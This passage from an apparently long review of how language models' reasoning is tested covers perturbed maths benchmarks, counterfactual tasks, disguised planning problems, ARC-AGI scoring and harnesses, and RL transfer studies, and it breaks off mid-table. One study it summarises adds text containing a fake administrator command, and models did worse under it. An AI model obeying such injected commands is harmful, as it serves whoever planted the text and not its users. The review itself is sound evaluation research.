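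The post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests how much ambiguity matters. Apple hadn't released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 altered questions. On the full set, scores for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped about as much as in the original test. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were truly irrelevant, and only 117 questions were kept. On those, scores dropped by 0 to 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

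With 117 questions, the test could miss a drop of a few points, but not one of 30. A bigger problem is that GPT-5.5 chose which questions to keep, and it may have removed clauses that are irrelevant but tempting and kept those that models easily ignore. For example, it kept a remark that Luis had taken unpaid days off in February, in a question about a later period, but rejected a remark that some items had a different price last month. When Opus judged the clauses instead, it kept 36% of them, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. The drops were still indistinguishable from zero, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-5.5's stricter standard. Much of the original effect probably came from ambiguity, at least for these three models, but the question about Liam's shopping shows that not all of it did.

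A different control adds a clause that contains the same digits but has no bearing on the calculation. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), this clause lowered accuracy by 5.2 points when the models wrote out their reasoning, about half as much as a misleading clause. The same kind of clause without digits had no measurable effect. An extra number therefore lowers accuracy somewhat even when nothing in the text suggests using it.

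### What newer models do with these questions

New numbers alone now make little difference to good models. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, 1,000 pairs of original and altered questions from GSM-Symbolic. It scored 97.9% on the originals and 96.6% on the altered questions. In 18 pairs it got only the original right, and in five it got only the altered question right. The pairs come from just 100 templates, so they are far from 1,000 independent tests.

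Letting Haiku write a program for each question didn't help. It then scored 97.2% and 95.5%, and 31 pairs went from right to wrong. Up to nine of those came from a single template, in which Allan buys 60 cannolis and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". Kutakh takes this as a case where a program locks in a misreading while ordinary written reasoning stays flexible. But "the number of cannolis" could mean the 60 Allan bought or all the cannolis he now has, so the program may have followed the other reading.

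*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models on the same 100 questions altered in seven ways, each at five levels. Gemini 2.5 Flash coped well with irrelevant context, unlike GPT-4o-mini. All four models did much worse when the added text contained conflicting instructions, such as a fake command from an administrator. When a question had an impossible premise, they tended to calculate an answer instead of pointing out the problem.

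School mathematics may have become too easy to reveal a weakness. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) applies similar changes to competition problems. In one of the examples it lists, experts edited a problem without changing its answer, and GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 70% to 20%. This result can't show how common such failures are, because it comes from a single listed example and the edits relied on mathematical conventions and unstated assumptions.

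### New rules and the check that goes with them

Changing the rules is a more demanding test because the old answer is wrong. In ordinary arithmetic, 45 + 38 = 83. In base 9, which has no digit 9, 5 + 8 makes one nine with 4 left over, so we write 4, carry 1 and get 84. The procedure is the same, but some of the memorised sums no longer apply.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) tested language models on altered versions of 11 tasks, including arithmetic in other bases and chess openings from a changed starting position. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), the models were GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2, which were leading models at the time. The models did substantially worse under the altered rules, with or without a prompt to reason step by step, but in most cases they still beat chance, which a model that could only recite familiar answers would not have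 done.

A low score could also mean that the model had ignored or misunderstood the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, an easy question that depends on the same rule. For base 9, a check might ask which number comes after 18 (the answer is 20). GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the changed tasks than on the familiar versions, which Wu and colleagues regard as a sign that its abstract ability is limited.

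The check rules out the simplest misunderstanding, but knowing a rule doesn't make it easy to use. Most people who understand base 9 would still add more slowly in it and make more mistakes. Small errors also add up in a problem that uses the rule several times, while the check uses it only once.

Base 8 would be a closer comparison for base 9 than base 10 is. Bases 8 and 9 are about equally awkward to calculate in, but base 8 is much more common in computing. If a model did far better in base 8 than in base 9, the difficulty of working outside base 10 couldn't explain the gap.

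### Shuffled alphabets

The same dispute arose over letter-string analogies. If *abc* changes to *abd*, then *ijk* would usually change to *ijl*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu had reported that GPT-3 solved such problems about as well as people, but critics suspected that its success depended on the alphabet being familiar.

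Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, shuffled the alphabet or replaced it with symbols. If the new order begins *g t b m q r d* and *gtb* changes to *gtm*, for example, then *mqr* should change to *mqd*. They gave these problems to people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the simpler problems, people continued to do well, but the models' accuracy dropped sharply. As a check, the researchers asked the models which letter came before or after a given one in the new alphabet, and the models usually answered correctly.

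The human group makes this stronger evidence than the base 9 scores, because people should also have struggled if a shuffled alphabet were simply much harder. But people are very used to finding a place in a list they can see, and a language model may have trouble with that step for reasons unrelated to analogy.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, argue that GPT-4 did badly in the critics' experiments because it had trouble counting positions in the alphabet, and that it could still identify the analogy. When they let GPT-4 run code to count reliably, it did about as well as people. Without code, it did as badly as in the critics' experiments.

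The experiment supports them on the narrower point. A program can look up the positions of letters, but the model first has to work out which relation the example shows and write code that applies it. A model that couldn't work out the analogy would have gained little from being able to count. Difficulty with counting is a less complete explanation in light of Lewis and Mitchell's checks, because the models could usually find a neighbouring letter without code. It is more convincing for problems that involve letters two or more places apart or require many lookups. A model that fails without code is still less robust than the people it was compared with.

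Code helped here but not in Kutakh's experiment, probably because the models made different errors. Haiku could already do the arithmetic, so a program had little to correct. GPT-4 seems to have lost track of positions, which a program can fix.

### Planning without meaningful names

Changing only the names in a problem should make no logical difference. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues tested whether it affects language models' performance. Their puzzle, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the rules of the block-stacking puzzle Blocksworld but describes them in unrelated words, so that picking up a block becomes "attack". Early language models did poorly on the original version, and some solved none of the renamed problems.

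Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, ran a much harder test on newer models, and later added models from 2026. The usual block-stacking tasks had at most 5 blocks and could be solved in 16 steps or fewer. The new test included tasks with up to 477 blocks and plans of over 1,000 steps, as well as seven other kinds of problem, such as deliveries and warehouse puzzles. The researchers generated 45 new tasks of each kind, replaced every name with a random string in the disguised version, and checked each plan with a program. The models had no tools. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each solved:

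| Solver | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |

Classical planners are search programs written for such problems. They treat names as arbitrary labels, so renaming doesn't affect them. This confirms that the underlying problems are the same. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The language models needed vastly more computing power, so the table compares only the solvers' results, not their efficiency.

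Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over the best planner is small. On the delivery problems, the model solved four more tasks with random names than with ordinary ones, which suggests that differences of a few tasks are noise. But the overall change since GPT-4.1 is far too large to be noise. A model that solves 231 disguised tasks can't depend entirely on familiar words.

A model might still recognise a disguised puzzle. In its visible reasoning, Gemini often identified four of the eight kinds of problem, including block stacking, from their structure alone, but it never identified the other four. With the disguise, Gemini solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 on the kinds it recognised and from 141 to 134 on the others. If its performance depended mainly on recognition, the loss should have been much larger on the kinds it never identified.

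The remaining drops have several possible causes. Common words are often a single token, while random strings usually split into several, so a disguised problem contains more tokens that the model must copy correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more reasoning on the disguised tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, which may explain some of its failures. A person would also find it harder to keep track of trucks and cities with names like "xq7vb".

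Heavier changes to a problem's text make the results even harder to interpret. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) covers 13 alterations of competition mathematics problems. All the models handled changes of wording fairly well, but open models did much worse when the text was scrambled, and some fell to 0% on certain alterations. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on average, which the paper attributes to the model misclassifying the strange text as an attack. If that is right, its score mostly measures a safety behavior, and researchers would have to read its answers to check. DataAlchemy's format test had a related problem, because deleting a symbol could change the question.

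### Re-spelled languages and human controls

LingOly-TOO disguises puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver works out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) describes the original collection, LingOly, which has 1,133 problems from 90 puzzles. Most of the languages are rare or extinct, but a few are widely spoken, and a model trained on Italian text can solve a puzzle about Italian without working anything out from the examples.

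The remedy is to change the spelling consistently. The Italian words *gatto* and *gatti* ("cat" and "cats") might become *pekku* and *pekka*, and *libro* and *libri* ("book" and "books") would then become *radmu* and *radma*. The plural still replaces one final vowel with another, so a solver can find the rule, but knowing Italian no longer helps. Linguists have to design the changes, because a careless substitution could destroy a sound pattern the puzzle depends on.

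Re-spelling could still make a puzzle harder for reasons unrelated to memory, for example by making words easy to confuse. *Think Fast* (2026), which uses LingOly-TOO to compare models with people, assumes that re-spelling adds no such difficulty. Four medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad estimated how long each level of puzzle takes, from 8 minutes for the easiest to 75 for the hardest, and the paper gives every re-spelled version the same estimate as the original.

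A human control group could test that assumption. An experimenter could recruit people who don't know the language and give half of them the puzzles in the original spelling and half in the new one. Since neither group could draw on knowledge of the language, any difference between their scores would measure the difficulty the re-spelling itself adds. If the group with the new spelling scored 5 points lower and a model's score dropped by 20, about 15 points of the model's drop would need another explanation. Some of that could come from the way the new words split into tokens, which a human group can't measure. The experimenter could estimate that part by re-spelling puzzles in languages the model doesn't know.

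## Puzzles whose rule the solver must discover

In most of the tests so far, the experimenter gives the model a rule to follow, but in the linguistics puzzles the solver has to find the rule from a few examples. In the ARC-AGI tests, the solver does the same with coloured grids instead of words. François Chollet created the first of these tests in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles of the same kind, and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 with small games without instructions.

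A wrong answer is harder to interpret in these tests because the solver may have found no rule, found an unintended rule that also fits the examples, or found the right rule but made a mistake applying it.

### An ARC item

Each item has a few demonstrations, which are pairs of grids before and after some change, and a test grid to which the solver must apply the same change. Grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and models usually receive them as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour. Here is a small example modelled on a public item, with slashes between the rows:

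| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 0 0 5 / 0 5 0 / 5 0 0 | 3 3 3 / 4 4 4 / 2 2 2 |
| Second demonstration | 5 0 0 / 0 0 5 / 0 0 5 | 2 2 2 / 3 3 3 / 3 3 3 |
| Test | 0 5 0 / 0 5 0 / 5 0 0 | ? |

Each input row contains a single 5, and each output row is all one colour. In the first demonstration, a 5 on the right gives a row of 3s, a 5 in the middle gives 4s and a 5 on the left gives 2s. The second demonstration fits this rule, so the answer is 4 4 4 / 4 4 4 / 2 2 2. An answer counts only if every cell is correct.

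Other rules fit the demonstrations too. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a program that uses one such rule to extend the original item to wider grids, dividing each row into three regions. A solver would have little reason to think of this rule. ARC therefore depends on solvers sharing a preference for simple rules about objects, numbers and basic geometry. Chollet chose these ideas because he wanted the test to rely on what people know without training.

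### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, the solver sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. It can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody explains what the actions do or how to win, so it has to find out by acting and watching what changes. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the solver has learned.

The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, then

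level score = (h / a)²

up to a cap slightly above 1. The baseline is roughly the median among the people who completed the level. A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that doesn't finish the level gets nothing. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the last is worth a third of the score and the first a fifteenth.

A score of 40% can therefore mean that a model completed every level with about 60% more actions than people needed, or that it matched them on the first three levels and then got stuck. The second seems closer to what happens. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the mechanics.

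### Keeping the hidden games new

The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the test's designers try to keep it unfamiliar. They published only 25 of the 135 games. The foundation uses another 55, called semi-private, to test commercial models over the internet, accepting a small risk of leaks. It keeps the last 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder and use many mechanics that don't appear in the public ones.

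The designers also checked that the games differ from each other. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. They also ran random players for up to a million steps to make sure nobody could pass the later levels by luck.

To check that the games were fair, the designers recruited 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games. Ten people attempted each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of them solved completely the first time they encountered it. When the foundation writes that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person scores 100%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the foundation's gameplay logs that the average tester scored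 48% on the public games.

### How fast the scores rose

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 items, and the best entry in the 2024 competition solved 53.5%. On ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize reports a top competition score of 24% for 2025, at a cost of $0.20 per item. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026. Its scores aren't strictly comparable with those of competition entries, which have to run on a tight budget, but the budget limit alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

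On ARC-AGI-3 the rise took six months. These are scores on the semi-private games, all with the foundation's standard setup:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March (release) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Around 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The March figure is from the April revision of the foundation's paper. Just before ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* announced the 1.5%, the foundation reworded its prompt to invite models more explicitly to write notes for later turns. It didn't retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. The earliest scores might have been somewhat higher with the new prompt.

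### What the harness lets a model remember

ARC Prize reported scores of both 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the same games on the same day. The difference comes from the harness, mainly from what information the model can retain between moves.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can write notes in its visible reply and carry them forward, but it loses the private reasoning that led to each move. According to OpenAI's description in July, the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that each model's developer built. For Astra, this means keeping the private reasoning from one move to the next and summarising long conversations instead of dropping the oldest messages.

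OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra came out. When it switched on these two features for GPT-5.6 Sol, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own measurements of Astra show an even larger effect:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
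|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. This may be because a model that can't reason in private does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness preserves. The 61-point gain in the top row would have to come from the better handling of long conversations, since a model that does no private reasoning has none to keep. Neither company has published a test that separates the effects of the two features.

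ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure because every developer uses the same interface. It also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. After Astra's release, the most widely shared comparison was between its 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%.

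The Provider Adapter score is arguably better evidence of whether a model can discover an unfamiliar rule. The human testers remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, and a test that denies a model this memory partly measures how well it writes notes to itself. ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact, so some of the rise on the Standard harness may reflect better notes. But the Provider Adapter score measures the model together with its memory system, just as the scores with code tools on the logical formulas measured the model together with its tools.

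Both harnesses are general, but people also design harnesses for particular games. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three public games. In a variant of one game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a custom system that reached 100% on the public games in July 2026. Anyone can get that score by replaying a human player's moves, so ARC Prize leaves results on the public games off its official leaderboard.

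### Why a public format stops being unfamiliar

Even if no model has seen a hidden item, the item can still resemble puzzles used in training. Once developers know the format, they can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the answers with a program, and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation's paper describes this process and estimates that it can scale to millions of puzzles. A new ARC item would then differ from the training puzzles in little except its exact grid. Such training can help a great deal, as it did in Srivastava and colleagues' experiment.

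The foundation believes that this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its evidence is a passage from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think that refers to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are ARC's colour codes, but the prompt contained only digits and mentioned neither colours nor ARC, so the codes must have been in the model's training data. This alone doesn't show that the training included millions of practice puzzles, since the codes also appear in public discussions of ARC. According to *PotARCin*, o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 were also reportedly trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 training items, which are intended for that purpose.

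ARC-AGI-3 has the same problem. Its designers made the hidden games different from the public ones, and the official leaderboard is meant for models that nobody has specially prepared. But the foundation can't inspect a commercial model's training data, and three of the games had been public since July 2025. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public. Opus 5 scored far higher than the older Claude Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3, but the two were statistically tied on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. This suggests that some of the gain is specific to ARC's format, but it is one comparison on one other benchmark.

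Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the rise comes from practice on similar puzzles. Models are unlikely to have earned their scores on hidden games by recalling particular solutions, because each game has its own mechanics that the model has to discover. But they may have practised the general skill of playing small grid games without instructions, which is much harder to rule out. Someone who has played hundreds of these games will press each key once, look for a counter on the edge of the screen and guess the goal early.

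The number of actions doesn't distinguish fast learning from prior practice either. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used 51.7% fewer actions per level, on average, than the human baseline. Both a very fast learner and a player with a lot of practice would use fewer actions than people who had never seen such a game.

A more informative test would give older and newer models puzzles in a new, unpublished format at the same time. If the newer models kept most of their lead, practice on ARC's format couldn't explain that lead.

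### Right answers from unintended rules

Even on a new puzzle, a model may get the right answer without finding the intended rule. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute tested this by asking models to state their rule along with the answer. The group used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles it had published in 2023. The set has 480 test grids, and each puzzle centres on one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

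Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Team members then sorted the stated rules into three groups. A rule could match the intended idea, fit the demonstrations in some unintended way, or fail to fit them. For comparison they used answers and rules that people had given in the 2023 study. These are the results when the models received the grids as digits and could run code:

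| Solver | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the colours that occur least often, put their digits in order and take the second smallest. This fits the demonstrations and happens to give the right answer, but it would fail if someone swapped the colours' digits. The study became known for surface "shortcuts" like this one.

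The human data are incomplete. The 2023 study collected rules only for correct answers, and about 19% of those were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these had been unintended rules, the human share would be about 26%, nearly the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, so people probably relied on the intended ideas more often than o3, but the true difference may be smaller than the one in the table.

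People also saw pictures, while the models received digits, whose numerical order is as apparent as their position. Nothing in the prompt indicates that this order is irrelevant. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people given digits might use some of the same shortcuts, but nobody has tested this. A high score on the digit version still isn't enough to show that a model uses humanlike concepts, which is their narrower conclusion.

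A stated rule may also differ from what the model did, as with the written reasoning discussed earlier. Beger and colleagues found that the answer followed from the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. Classifying the rules required some judgement, but when four people independently classified 192 of them, pairs agreed 84.8% of the time on average.

When the models saw pictures, exact match instead understated their reasoning, because it counted a wrong grid as a failure even if the model had found the rule. Using code, o3 got 29.2% of the answers right but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the items. It often found the rule but drew the wrong grid, partly because the models had trouble reading a grid's size from an image.

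### Testing one rule many times

Those three models are now old, and later work uses generated items to test newer ones more thoroughly. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a generator for puzzles on the same 16 concepts and produced 1,600 new ones, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids. Eight open models averaged 31% on the new puzzles and 54% on the original ConceptARC. Contamination may explain part of the gap, since the original has been public since 2023, but the new puzzles may also be harder. In the new counting puzzles, for example, the solver has to draw the count as stripes over the input grid instead of as separate bars.

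The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 63.5% of the test grids correctly. It got at least one grid right in 93% of the puzzles but all ten right in only 23%. If its errors were independent and equally likely on every grid, it would have got all ten right in about 1% of puzzles, so it must have handled some rules reliably. In the others, it may have found only part of the rule, or found the whole rule and made mistakes applying it.

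Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small 18-million-parameter network from scratch on the demonstrations alone. With three demonstrations per puzzle, it got 17.6% of the test grids right. With 24, it got 77.4%, more than any of the large models got with three. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from having so few examples, and more examples of the same rule can make up for a very large difference in model size.

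*PotARCin* varies the question instead of the grid, using five additional tests of each puzzle's rule. The model must write a program for the rule, judge whether other examples follow it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. Five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 63 to 89% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training items in the usual way, but passed all five additional tests on 21 to 58% of them. On 50 new handmade puzzles, they passed all five on 1 to 8%, though the researchers estimate that these puzzles are harder than ARC-AGI-1.

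Passing five tests is harder than passing one, even for a solver that understands the rule, because each test is another chance to make a mistake. Beger and colleagues measured this effect on 20 items that GPT-5.4 had passed completely. Five different tests exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while repeating a single type of test five times did so in 20.2%. Most of these failures would have turned up without changing the type of test, so ordinary unreliability seems to account for much of the drop.

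They also report that models often contradict their own correct programs, and take this as a sign of hollow understanding. On ARC-AGI-1 items where a model had written a correct program but answered another test wrongly, the answer agreed with the program only 21.1% of the time. But a wrong answer should disagree with a correct program, so the low figure confirms that the models made mistakes on rules they could write as code. Careless slips would also produce such mistakes.

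## Reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks, and whether the gains carry over

Training a model on generated puzzles makes its later score on similar puzzles hard to interpret, as with ARC. Researchers can also run an experiment in which they train a model on one artificial task and test it on another. A model that gets better at string puzzles after practising them may only have learned their patterns. If it also gets better at number puzzles, it must have learned something that helps with both. That could be a way of breaking problems into steps, or just a habit of writing longer answers or putting the answer where the checker looks for it.

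Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning with a checker. The model attempts each problem several times without ever seeing a solution, a program marks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. If all the attempts at a problem fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them, so training has to start with problems the model can sometimes solve.

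### Nesting functions the model already knows

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this kind of training can teach a model to combine skills. They wrote 25 functions that change a string, for example by reordering or filtering its characters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve problems with the definitions shown, then fine-tuned it on its correct solutions with the definitions removed, so it had to remember what each function does.

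In the second stage, they divided the functions into two groups. They trained the model on nested pairs from one group, such as func_2(func_16(x)), with a reward that depended only on the final answer. They tested it on the other group, whose functions it had only applied one at a time. For comparison, they also tried reinforcement learning on single functions, and rejection fine-tuning (training the model on its own correct solutions) on the same nested pairs.

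| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | about 30% |

The model in the top row got about 90% of single functions right. Applying one after the other at that accuracy would have solved about 81% of pairs, so the model could apply the functions but didn't combine them. Training on pairs largely fixed this, and the trained model also solved about 15% of problems with four functions. It ignored or misread the nesting much less often, and 55% of its remaining failures were mistakes on a single function.

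The weak result for rejection fine-tuning is consistent with LLaMA's low score on new combinations in DataAlchemy. Both suggest that imitating worked solutions can be a poor way to teach a model to combine skills, even when the model wrote the solutions itself.

Yuan and colleagues also found transfer to Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. After practising nested string functions, a model solved 35% of Countdown problems at the third level of difficulty without any training on combined Countdown problems, though it needed to have learned the basic Countdown skills first. Patterns specific to strings can't explain this result, so it is the best evidence in the study that the model learned something general about combining steps.

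It is less clear how new that ability was. Llama's original training included computer code, which is full of nested function calls, so the model could very likely already interpret expressions like f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning may have taught it to apply a familiar operation to functions it had just memorised.

### Skills practised separately

A few months earlier, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) had reported a more negative result in *OMEGA*. They wrote generators for 40 kinds of mathematics problem, trained Qwen models on some problems and tested them on others. The models improved notably on harder versions of the problems they had been trained on. They improved much less on problems that required combining two skills, and little or not at all on problems that required a new strategy.

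Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models failed to combine skills because they had practised each one separately and so were never rewarded for combining them. The top row of the table above supports this. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that training on combined tasks improved the separate skills as well, but training on separate skills was not enough for the combined tasks.

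OMEGA's combinations can also require more than the two practised skills. In one example, a model practises finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the real roots of a polynomial. In the test, it must find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4, which is x² + 1. This divisor has no real roots. The first polynomial's only real root is 1 and the second's are 2 and −2, so a model that applied only what it had practised would conclude that the polynomials have no common factor.

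A different problem with the test of new strategies is that training gives the model no reason to try the strategy being tested. In one training question, the model must count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. Going through the cases gives 130. In the test question, the words have n letters, and there are n − 1 copies each of three letters. Here it is much easier to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that use only one letter, which gives 3ⁿ − 3. But training rewards going through the cases, because that works on the training questions. Subtraction is also a textbook method that the model has almost certainly seen. The result therefore shows that rewarding one method doesn't lead a model to switch to another, but not that the model can't think of anything new.

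### How much the model needs to know beforehand

*Select and Improve* (2026) describes its result as being in tension with Yuan and colleagues'. Its problems are chains of calculations, each of which needs the result of the one before. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations helped a great deal if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those examples it didn't help at all, although the model could do each calculation on its own.

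The difficulty of the practice problems may explain the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues started with problems that chain two calculations, which their model could sometimes solve. A model that can't yet solve those will rarely solve problems that chain three, so it gets almost no reward to learn from.

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) gives even more of the credit to fine-tuning. In its program-writing experiments, models learned to combine operations from a handful of examples that no shortcut could solve, while more than ten times as many examples that allowed shortcuts had no effect. Reinforcement learning preserved the ability but didn't extend it to deeper combinations. This fits the failures in DataAlchemy, where a wrong rule explained the training data as well as the right one.

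Other experiments do find that gains extend beyond the training tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins ordinary mathematics problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs solved 69.4% of chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on the original problems alone. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%. But the smaller model may have become more reliable on each problem without getting better at combining them. A chain of three requires three correct answers, so if errors were independent, a rise in accuracy on each problem from 74% to 89% would account for its whole gain.

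In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) use the shape of Countdown solutions to separate a model's ability to combine operations in new ways from its ability to handle longer problems. For example, (a + b) × (c − d) and a − (b × (c + d)) both use four numbers, but the second nests one operation inside another on the right. After reinforcement learning, models could use shapes that had not appeared in training. They mastered balanced shapes like the first one earliest and continued to have trouble with those that nest to the right, a weakness that a single score for all four-number problems would hide.

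### Better odds or new abilities

A model that improves after reinforcement learning may have gained a new ability, or it may just give an answer more often that it could already produce occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) from 2% to 60%. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128) rises only from 92% to nearly 100%, so by this measure the model could already solve the problem before training.

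Yang Yue and colleagues made this argument about real models in 2025. They found that models trained with reinforcement learning do better than their base models on one attempt, but that the advantage shrinks as the number of attempts grows. They concluded that what the base model can do still limits the training (as described in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025).

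Yuan and colleagues reply that this pattern holds only on tasks where the base model already does well. Pass@k can't rise much if it starts near 100%. On their nested functions, where the base model rarely succeeded even with many attempts, reinforcement learning raised pass@k substantially.

On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses at random will almost certainly be right at least once in 128 attempts, so a high pass@128 can be worthless as evidence of ability. A score of zero doesn't prove inability either, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average has an 88% chance of failing all 128. A long training run makes enough attempts to find and reinforce those rare successes.

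I also think the phrase "only better odds" understates the change. Most users ask a question once, so a model that is right 60% of the time is far more useful than one that is right 2% of the time. But this kind of improvement is weak evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar problems, because showing that requires improvement on problems it didn't practise.

### Models whose whole training is known

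Zhang and colleagues tried to settle the dispute by training models from scratch. The models had 100 million parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems, on subjects such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. A program parsed each solution, and an answer counted only if every step was also correct, so lucky guesses were unlikely to count.

In the main experiment, the first stage of training covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Zhang and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to problems from one of several ranges and tested the models on three:

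| Operations in the test problems | Base model | Effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
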